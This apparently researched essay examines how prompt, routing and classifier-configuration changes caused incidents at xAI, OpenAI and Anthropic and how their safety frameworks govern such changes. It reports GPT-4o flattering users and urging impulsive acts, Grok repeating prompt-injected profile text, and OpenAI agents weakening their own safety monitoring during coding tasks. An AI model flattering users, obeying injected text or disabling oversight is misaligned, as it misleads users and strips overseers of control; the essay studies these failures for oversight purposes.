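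By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right and about a third to the left, the latter mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions gave more neutral answers. The prompts clearly had a strong effect, though apparently not always the one xAI wanted.

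AI companies usually run their largest set of safety tests when they have a new model. A prompt edit doesn't create one, so it does not trigger those tests unless the company has a separate rule for prompts. Neumann and colleagues note that staff can change a prompt instantly and that developers rarely report systematic tests of prompts. (How company policies and the law define a new release is a separate question.)

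xAI said in July that it did have such a procedure. It tested changes to @grok before releasing them, and when it connected a new model to the bot, it also tested the bot's system prompt. The company did not say whether it had tested the update of 7 July. If it had, the tests missed the problem. If it had not, the staff involved may not have realised that a change to upstream code would alter the bot's instructions.

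### Exemption and circumvention

In May, xAI said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) also quoted this statement. In code review, a colleague reads and approves a proposed change before it takes effect. If the statement is accurate, xAI's rules already treated prompts as code in this respect more than a year before December 2026, and xAI had not needed an outage to adopt them.

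CrowdStrike's July 2024 crash happened even though its staff followed the company's process, so CrowdStrike had to change its policy. At xAI, by contrast, someone apparently broke a rule that might have prevented the May incident. The company needed to make the rule harder to break, for example by automatically rejecting any edit that a second person had not approved.

A review that one employee can bypass gives little protection against anyone determined to make a change. It is still better than an exemption, because most employees follow the rules and a reviewer can catch their honest mistakes. But if employees regularly skip the review and nobody objects, their changes are exempt in practice.

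The available evidence does not show how close xAI was to that point. In February, an employee changed the prompt without asking anyone, and Babuschkin did not mention a review process. xAI may have introduced one between February and May, or it may have had one all along and not enforced it. The company has not explained how the person in May got around the process, or how many others could have done the same. xAI is also the only source for the claim that the process existed.

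The July incident fits neither description well. xAI did not report that anyone had bypassed a review, and the engineers changed code, which may have been reviewed. As with Cloudflare's feature file, a program supplied the bad configuration, so a rule covering only manual edits to the prompt would not have applied.

Even a reviewer who read all the July instructions might have approved them. "Reply to the post just like a human" looks harmless, and xAI needed experiments to identify it as part of the problem. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness because it approved rules without running them. To find such faults before release, a company has to run the model with the complete prompt on realistic posts, including hateful ones. xAI did this only after the incident, by simulating the threads that had produced the worst replies.

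### The three remedies of May 2025

xAI announced three measures after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and track changes to it. It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems had missed.

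The second measure was the most important because it could stop a bad edit before users saw it. xAI has not described the checks, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work. It has not publicly blamed any later incident on an unauthorised prompt edit, which is mildly encouraging, but the checks did not prevent the July incident less than two months later.

The monitoring team also performed poorly in July, if it was already working by then. The bad instructions went live late in the evening, xAI noticed their effects the next morning, and the bot kept posting until the afternoon. Even if staff noticed only just before noon, more than three hours passed before they switched the bot off. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. Offensive text is harder to detect than a crash, because the service keeps running and many replies look normal, but users on X were already posting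 examples.

The three measures did not include a staged rollout, which would probably have reduced the number of hateful posts in July, although even one such post can spread widely on a public network.

Publishing the prompts had some clear benefits. The dated versions allowed the New York Times to run its experiment and researchers to follow xAI's edits in July. Readers could also see how xAI repaired Grok 4, a newer model. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows AI products closely, described on 15 July how xAI changed the prompts to correct both faults and published the edits. Such quick repairs are a good reason to keep prompts easy to change.

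But publishing prompts mainly helps outsiders notice a bad instruction once it is live, though it also discourages people who do not want others to see what they have done. It also depends on the company publishing the text it really uses. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending "politically correct" people never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. Anyone who looked for the cause on GitHub on 8 July would have found the other line about political correctness and had no way of knowing about this one.

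Willison called xAI's manual process for publishing prompts inadequate and suggested updating GitHub automatically whenever a new prompt went live. This would close a gap, because an employee who bypasses review can also fail to publish the edit. In a case like July's, it would work only if the system recorded the full text sent to the model, including anything other programs had added.

### Published prompts in 2026

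xAI does not seem to have kept its promise on publication. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, gives December 2025 as the date of the last update to xAI's prompts. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub, also showed no change for about six months. In April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI company publishing the system prompts of its chat service, so he evidently no longer counted xAI.

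xAI is unlikely to have left its prompts unchanged, given that it published edits on three days in a single week of July 2025. The institute still credits xAI with releasing its prompts "regularly", which is hard to reconcile with the date the institute gives. It also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although the company did not answer its survey.

Even a current file would leave out much of what shapes Grok's answers. Safety classifiers and routing rules need not appear in the system prompt. xAI can also retrain the model, which takes longer than editing a prompt but is harder for outsiders to trace. The Decoder reported that Grok had named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation before the February incident but no longer did in April 2025, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The site suspected fine-tuning or some other control. New search results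 or ordinary variation between answers could also explain the difference, and readers cannot tell which explanation is right from the published prompt. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about these other controls.

Grok's website accidentally exposed the prompts for several of its characters, including a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist", according to 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas*.

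The AI Futures Project recommends that companies publish their prompts and the documents that set out how they train models to behave, and that the law protect employees who report a secret version. It accepts that companies may need to withhold some passages, such as a list of dangerous weapons techniques that a model must not discuss. The proposal would make hidden instructions riskier for a company, but outsiders would still have to rely on insiders to expose them.

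### Later incidents

Configuration may have contributed to the controversy over Grok's sexualised images. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* examined the safety rules that xAI had published on GitHub. The rules prohibited help with child sexual abuse material, but they also instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily imply someone was underage. Ars Technica argued that this could make abusive images more likely, but did not show that it had caused any. The rules had been public for two months, and xAI had not changed them in that time.

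In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over such images. They allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If the allegation is true, the company deliberately offered the mode as a product setting, and a review meant to catch mistakes or unauthorised edits would not have stopped it.

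In August 2026, users put inflammatory text in their X profiles, and Grok repeated it in false and violent posts about Musk. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports Grok's explanation that this was a prompt injection, in which text from an outsider acts as an instruction to the model. xAI's staff do not appear to have changed anything, so neither a review of their edits nor a published system prompt would have prevented the posts.

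## April 2025 to 2026: prompts, defaults and routing at OpenAI and Anthropic

xAI never published the instruction behind Grok's "white genocide" replies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have explained several of their own failures in more detail, including which checks a change had passed and what those checks missed. In most of these cases the answers became worse, not dangerous. OpenAI's first detailed account makes a useful contrast with the rest, because that failure came from a new version of a model and not from configuration.

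### A model update that passed its checks

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had changed the model's weights, so the update went through the stricter release track. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks. Automated tests measured skills such as maths, coding and conversation. Experienced staff spent hours talking to the model to see how it felt to use. Safety tests could block the release, but they dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and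 comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

The results looked good, but some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. It relied on the numbers rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor way to settle the question. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it now thinks favoured agreeable answers. The test used the same kind of ratings as one measure of success, so a model that had learned to please people would probably do well on it.

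OpenAI watched the model for two days after the full release and by Sunday 27 April had decided something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was therefore a configuration change that served as the quick repair for a fault in the model's weights. OpenAI has not said how it tested the edit, but if its rules had required weeks of testing for every prompt change, users would have had to wait for the rollback.

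OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to give more weight to hands-on impressions, and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch. It also wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". These promises concern new model versions, but OpenAI did not say whether editing the system prompt would count as a launch.

The episode shows the limits of putting configuration changes through the same release process as models. In April 2025, doing so would have subjected prompts to OpenAI's existing tests, none of which checked for this fault.

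### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that assigned each prompt to one of four model variants, and an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. On 7 August part of this system, the autoswitcher, stopped working. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported.

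In his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman also announced changes to the router's "decision boundary" and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. He did not say what had broken, how OpenAI had tested the router or how long the company took to notice, so the fault could have been in code or in configuration.

OpenAI has not published the boundary, but a simple router would score each prompt's difficulty from 0 to 1 and send anything above 0.6 to the slower, more capable model. If three prompts scored 0.3, 0.65 and 0.9, the last two would go to that model. If someone then raised the boundary to 0.7, only the last would, and the person who wrote the second prompt would get a weaker answer even though neither model had changed.

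An evaluation of each model would give the same results before and after such an edit. To detect the edit's effect, a company has to test the whole service by sending prompts as a user would and checking the answers.

### Sending sensitive chats to another model

OpenAI also began using routing as a safety measure. On 2 September 2025 it said it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Its reason, given in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), was that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate.

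By 28 September the company was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that it could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder noted that these topics went beyond the acute distress described in the first announcement, and that users had found a variant apparently called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

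TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that paying customers complained of "silent overrides" and could not switch the system off. OpenAI had a good reason not to offer an off switch, since people in distress might be among the first to use it, but it had much less reason to make users ask which model had answered.

A month later OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped with the work, and that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. The two September statements about the router give no comparable results, such as how often it missed someone in distress or mistook an ordinary conversation for a sensitive one. OpenAI may have measured both, but it published much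 more about the new model than about the rule that decided which model to use.

### Claude requests on the wrong servers

From early August 2025, some users noticed that Claude's answers had become less reliable. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults. The fullest account is *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, which Sam McAllister wrote for the company in September 2025. It begins with a routing error.

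Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could read up to a million tokens at once. On 5 August its routing system began mistakenly sending about 0.8 percent of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which made the answers worse. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change was unrelated to the longer inputs, but it greatly increased the number of misdirected requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

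About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. This share can be much higher than the 0.8 percent rate because a user can send many requests. If each request independently has probability *p* of going to the wrong server, the chance that at least one of *n* requests goes there is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.8 percent, a user reaches a 30 percent chance after about 45 requests. At 16 percent, the chance is already about 29 percent after two.

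The routing was "sticky", so a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before. This concentrated the bad answers on fewer people, who could get several in a row while their colleagues noticed nothing.

The second fault was a configuration error on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September.

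The third was a code fault. To save time, Anthropic's software considered only the most probable candidates for each next token, using an approximate method to find them. A compiler bug sometimes made this method discard the most probable token. A workaround added in December 2024 hid the bug until late August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. Cloudflare's engineers had made a similar mistake before the 2019 outage.

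In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic said its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Those rules are worth keeping, but they make a company more dependent on complaints. In *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the faults.

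A service that stops working is much easier to notice than one that gives worse answers. On 14 December 2025, a network routing misconfiguration dropped requests to some Claude models. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) gives the duration as 78 minutes, from 13:25 to 14:43 Pacific time. The August routing error, which let requests through but made the answers worse, lasted a month.

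After the September investigation, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the systems that serve customers, and better debugging tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought the company relied too much on evaluations and seemed to lack unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. Unit tests would have suited the compiler bug better than the routing error, which came from how several parts worked together. The promised measures should help Anthropic find such errors sooner, but they did not include releasing routing changes to a small share of traffic first.

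### Prompts and feature flags in OpenAI's Codex

Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, complained that it had become worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report from the Codex team, found several small causes rather than a single large one. One was slightly weaker results on some older hardware. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

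To make the search easier, engineers removed more than 60 feature flags and started removing 80 more. Google had lacked such a flag before its June 2025 outage, but a flag left in place after a rollout adds to the configuration. If each can be on or off, 140 flags have 2¹⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁴². Engineers can ignore nearly all of these because most flags do not affect one another, but nobody can test every combination that might matter.

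The team also ran evaluations on two months of changes to the Codex prompts and found that the changes had not caused a decline. This suggests that the team had not run the same evaluations before release, although it may have run others. OpenAI moved all its staff to the set-up that customers used, which means that at least some employees had been using a different one.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

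Anthropic had another long run of complaints in the spring of 2026, this time only about Claude Code and two related products. Customers who used the models directly through its developer interface were not affected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, the software around the models that assembles the text they read, chooses their settings and runs their tools.

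| Change | Kind | In effect | Checks before release | What the checks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered | Configuration | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Internal evaluations | How much users would mind |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour | Code | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Code reviews, automated tests, use by staff | Clearing on every later turn |
| Length limits in the system prompt | Configuration | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Several weeks of internal tests | A 3 percent drop on a wider set of tests |

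**Reasoning effort** is a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. More thinking usually gives a better answer but takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. When Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. Some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen, so on 4 March the company changed the default to medium.

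Anthropic's evaluations had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company had judged the loss of quality worth accepting. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that internal checks failed to catch any of the three problems, which is too harsh in this case because the tests had detected the loss.

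Anthropic told users about the new default in a message inside the program and later made the setting easier to see, but most users left it at medium. For them, the change had much the same effect as a switch to a slightly weaker model. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April and chose a still higher level for Opus 4.7, which it released nine days later.

The second change was meant to save money and time for users returning to an old session. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it made a particular edit. Anthropic caches recently used text, which makes the next request cheaper, but removes it after a period of inactivity, so a user who returned after an hour would have to pay to process the whole session again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, quoted by InfoQ, gave the extreme example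 of a 900,000-token session, in which one message could use up a large part of a customer's allowance.

Engineers meant the program to drop older reasoning once, on the first request after such a pause, but it also dropped reasoning on every later request. Suppose Claude wrote reasoning A, B and C in three turns after the pause. The fourth request should have included all three, but it contained only C. As Claude kept working, it had less and less record of its own decisions and became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which probably explains why some users reached their limits unusually quickly.

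This was a code bug, and the change that caused it had passed more checks than either of the configuration changes. Several people and automated tools had reviewed it, and it had passed unit tests, tests of the whole program and a period of use by staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the fault on many of Anthropic's own machines, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

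Anthropic described a session left idle for an hour as a corner case, but Simon Willison, the programmer who had followed xAI's prompts, used such sessions routinely. He had 11 of them open when he read the report, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones (Willison, 2026). One heavy user does not establish how common this was, but his experience suggests that Anthropic's tests, like CrowdStrike's 12 automated cases, left out something customers did.

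The third change was an edit to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The company tested the instruction for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it with the new model on 16 April.

While looking into the other complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. A Reddit user cited by InfoQ claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt afterwards, but these may well have been other lines.

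Anthropic added the line to suit Opus 4.7, but people who stayed with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 received it too. The launch of Opus 4.7 altered how those models behaved, even though their weights had not changed.

### Why the faults looked like one vague decline

The three changes began on different dates and affected different people, so users' accounts of them could conflict. Someone who had set the effort to high and always started new sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Someone who kept the default setting and often returned to old sessions would have seen Claude Code get worse on 4 March and again on 26 March, improve in two steps by 10 April, and get worse again on 16 April.

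An average across all users also hides a fault that affects only some of them. If results get 15 percent worse in a tenth of sessions, the overall average falls by 1.5 percent. That drop is easy to mistake for normal variation, especially when people are trying the product on harder tasks or becoming less impressed by it. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback.

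Even a drop that affects everyone takes a lot of testing to confirm. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of tasks with the old prompt and 77 percent with the new one. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of tasks needed for each prompt:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

With that many tasks, the comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Running the same tasks with both prompts can considerably reduce the number needed. But a test with 100 tasks would usually miss such a drop, so finding "no regressions" in a small set of tests is weak evidence that a prompt is harmless.

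One test machine would have been enough to expose the fault in CrowdStrike's update, but an AI company that gives a new prompt to a small group of users may see nothing unusual for days. A staged rollout therefore protects other users only if the first group is large enough and the company waits long enough before expanding it.

Outsiders with detailed records could sometimes see more than the averages showed. InfoQ reported that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude now more often edited files straight away instead of researching the problem first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's report does not confirm all her findings, but they fit well with a lower effort setting and lost reasoning.

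### The controls Anthropic promised

Anthropic's response included several controls that software companies already use for code:

- a broad set of evaluations, run separately for each model, for every change to Claude Code's system prompt
- further tests that remove one line at a time, and new tools for reviewing prompt changes and tracing them later
- limits that keep an instruction meant for one model away from the others
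- a soak period (a wait during which staff watch for problems), wider evaluations and gradual rollout for any change that might make the product less capable
- more employees using exactly the version that customers have

For Claude Code, this comes close to CrowdStrike's decision to treat content as code. The first promise is the firmest, because it covers every prompt change and nobody has to decide beforehand which ones are risky. Soak periods and gradual rollout depend on somebody recognising that a change could reduce quality. Anthropic knew that changing the effort setting could do so, but it would have been less likely to see the risk in the idle-session change, which was meant to make the program more efficient without affecting its answers.

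The promise to test every prompt change also applies only to Claude Code, and the report does not cover the prompts in Anthropic's chat app. It discusses how well the model works, but not whether a new prompt might make the model less safe. Anthropic may test for that separately.

Anthropic did not promise to tell users whenever it changes the prompt. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ considered it deceptive to change a prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. "Deceptive" seems too strong without evidence of intent, but the point about benchmarks is right, because a score applies to a model with the prompt and settings used in the test.

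Users also complained about a routing rule that the April report does not cover. Claude Code passes some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper and less capable model, and shows this only in its detailed logs. Someone using Claude Code interactively may notice a poor result and correct it, but in an automated process the mistake may go unnoticed until several steps later.

### Who approves classifier lists and thresholds

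The companies have published much less about their safety classifiers than about their prompts. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and if the score reaches a threshold, the system blocks the request, slows it down or sends it to another model. The invented figures below show what one edit to the threshold could do if 1,000 out of a million requests were dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests stopped | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests stopped |
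|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 850 | 150 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold halves the number of dangerous requests that get through, but it blocks five times as many harmless ones. A company under pressure from annoyed customers might want to raise it again. Either edit could affect safety more than many model updates, and neither changes the weights of the model or the classifier.

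When OpenAI suspected GPT-5.3-Codex users of risky cybersecurity work, it sent their requests to another model, according to a notice in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum. The notice also described a plan to notify these users of the rerouting, which had evidently begun without notifications. For GPT-5.6, an OpenAI help page shows messages that tell users about extra safety checks and offer a faster, less capable model instead.

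Notifying people is considerate and also helps a company find its mistakes. Users' complaints contributed to nearly every discovery described above, and their complaints are less useful if they do not know that another model has answered them.

OpenAI says in its developer documentation that its safeguards act when suspicious activity exceeds a "defined threshold". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published who may change such a threshold or a classifier's list of terms, what tests a change must pass, or whether a second person must approve it. Both may have strict internal procedures. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a list of blocked terms would help people avoid them, but a company could describe its approval process without revealing any terms or thresholds.

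The same OpenAI documentation advises customers to hold high-risk actions by AI agents for human approval, keep audit logs, and refuse the action if no review is available. Applying these rules to OpenAI's own thresholds would resolve most of the open questions.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list new models, usage limits and changes to the effort settings that users can choose. Public changelog entries of this kind describe what changed, but not how the company tested the change or who approved it.

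### Changes made by AI agents

People increasingly use AI agents to do this work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* says that its engineers used Codex to adapt the harness for the new model and to find bugs in how the harness assembled the model's context. Agents have also changed safety systems without being asked to. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine coding tasks.

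A rule that requires employees to get approval for their edits may not cover an agent's edits, and it would not have covered the program that produced Cloudflare's feature file. But that program did the same narrow job every five minutes, so engineers could have specified in advance what a valid file looked like. An agent with a general instruction and broad access can change a prompt, a threshold or an alert that its user never mentioned. The user may not know there is a change to submit for review, so the system that stores the setting has to enforce the approval requirement.

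## 2025 to 2026: which changes count as a new model release under company policies and law

A system that enforces approval needs rules about which changes require it. For the most serious risks, such as help with making biological weapons, the largest AI companies have published such rules, and governments have begun to add legal duties. The drafters were mainly thinking of new models, but some of the rules also cover other changes.

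A company might release a very capable model and rely on a safety classifier to stop people from using it to develop weapons. On four different days, its staff might then rewrite the system prompt, add an entry to the classifier's block list, write a new routing rule, and switch the classifier off, all without changing the model's weights. Switching off the classifier often should lead to a new review, though adding to the block list almost never does. If configuration were completely exempt, none of the four changes would lead to one.

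### OpenAI: new and updated deployments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The current version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that it was still "the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

Before a deployment that the framework covers, staff run automated tests of what the model can do and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches OpenAI's High capability level, the company also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. A committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

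OpenAI's framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach one of its danger levels, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. One example is a "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". A deployment includes more than the model, so a company can update a deployment without changing the model's weights.

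Switching off the classifier falls under the framework because the Safeguards Report would have relied on the classifier and would no longer describe the service accurately. Adding an entry to the block list would not make the report any less accurate, so OpenAI would not need a new report.

Prompts and routing rules are harder to classify. OpenAI's examples of changed deployment conditions are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features, all of which let users do more. A prompt that only shortens answers does not resemble these. But a prompt can also tell the model to refuse certain chemistry questions, and a routing rule can send suspicious requests to a more restricted model. If the Safeguards Report relied on either, changing it could make the report inapplicable.

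Under OpenAI's framework, changing a model's weights by compressing or fine-tuning it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures if OpenAI has already found the model to be below the High level, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. CrowdStrike chose its controls by the technical form of a change. OpenAI's choice depends, at least on paper, on whether earlier findings still hold, and a configuration change can cast doubt on them even when a change to the weights does not.

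OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases, but an employee first has to recognise that a case is doubtful. An engineer who turns off a classifier because of false alarms may consider this maintenance. OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments, so turning off one could undermine several Safeguards Reports.

OpenAI can also deliberately lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible for a planned reduction but would do little about an unplanned one.

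AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance. This weakness affects later changes as well as launches. Even if the Safety Advisory Group reviewed a proposal to switch off the classifier, it would have no fixed standard for judging whether the remaining safeguards were good enough.

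### Google DeepMind: new capabilities and safety cases

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls for a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the company first releases a new frontier model outside Google. A later version needs another assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes these could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Staff check for such increases after a round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run.

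None of the four changes involves training the model, so none would start this check. Retraining the classifier would give it new weights, but that probably would not start the check either, just as a new block list would not. The framework defines frontier models as highly general ones that can do a wide range of tasks, and a classifier built for one job would not normally qualify.

Google DeepMind has separate rules for safeguards, which it calls deployment mitigations. These safeguards include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, which is what safety classifiers usually do. When a model reaches one of the most serious capability levels, staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The company releases the model outside Google only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. Staff also submit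 "material updates to a safety case" to that body.

The rule leaves a gap because it covers updates to the safety case, not changes to the safeguard itself. If staff revise the safety case before they switch off the classifier, the governance body will see the proposal. If they switch it off first, the safety case becomes wrong, but there is no update to submit until someone revises it. The framework provides for updates that result from monitoring a model after release, including incident reports, but has no equivalent provision for a safeguard that the company itself decides to remove.

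Google DeepMind's published framework does not clearly forbid staff from dropping an important classifier without review, though the company is unlikely to want this and an internal rule may well forbid it. At the lower "tracked" capability levels, the company does not require a safety case, only an assessment of the remaining risk, which it "may" update after release. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework's governance section as thin and too dependent on internal judgment. The criticism seems fair here, since outsiders cannot tell who would have to approve dropping a classifier.

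### Anthropic: a report every three to six months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties risk reporting mostly to a schedule. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

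A new prompt or routing rule would not normally lead to an extra analysis. But the regular report covers the safeguards in place on its cut-off date, whatever has changed since the last report. This is an advantage over the other two companies' rules, because nobody has to decide at the time of each edit whether it is important enough to restart the process.

Anthropic used to tie its assessments more closely to training. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, it repeated its comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently the company uses it) or six months of post-training improvements. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has since revised it four times to address other matters, such as capability thresholds and outside reviewers.

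Between Risk Reports, Anthropic can change its safeguards without a new assessment. It promises either to follow the practices it has described or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure ongoing changes do not significantly increase the risk.

Switching off the classifier permanently would also conflict with the policy because Anthropic says it will maintain protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, that are at least as robust as its present ones. If Anthropic switched it off for an afternoon, it would have to report a noteworthy lapse, but the "strong attempt" to avoid extra risk explicitly concerns ongoing changes, not temporary ones. This is a weak point because a short lapse can do a lot of damage, as it did when CrowdStrike's faulty file was available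 for only 78 minutes.

A report's cut-off date can be up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after one cut-off date could go unreported for about seven months. These reports can discourage careless changes and help outsiders judge the company's record, but they cannot stop a bad edit from taking effect.

Anthropic evidently expects to change its safeguards often. Its policy page, Anthropic (2026), still includes non-binding plans from October 2024 to update classifiers regularly with newly discovered attacks. If staff could not immediately fix a weakness that attackers had found, they would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce its safety rules. A system prompt edited for this purpose is a safeguard, and removing the added lines later could be a noteworthy change, while an edit that only affected the tone of answers would not be.

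Routing can matter for the same reason. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. If a routing rule applies those exemptions, a mistake in the rule could give many other people access to the model without the classifiers. All the safeguards would still be switched on, so a company that checked only for disabled classifiers would miss the problem.

The promise to report changes also covers the company's internal safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes in a detailed appendix how the company monitors internal use of its models, including with classifiers that can block actions. If an employee or AI agent weakened these controls, Anthropic would have to mention it in a later report, provided it found out and considered the change noteworthy.

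### European and American law

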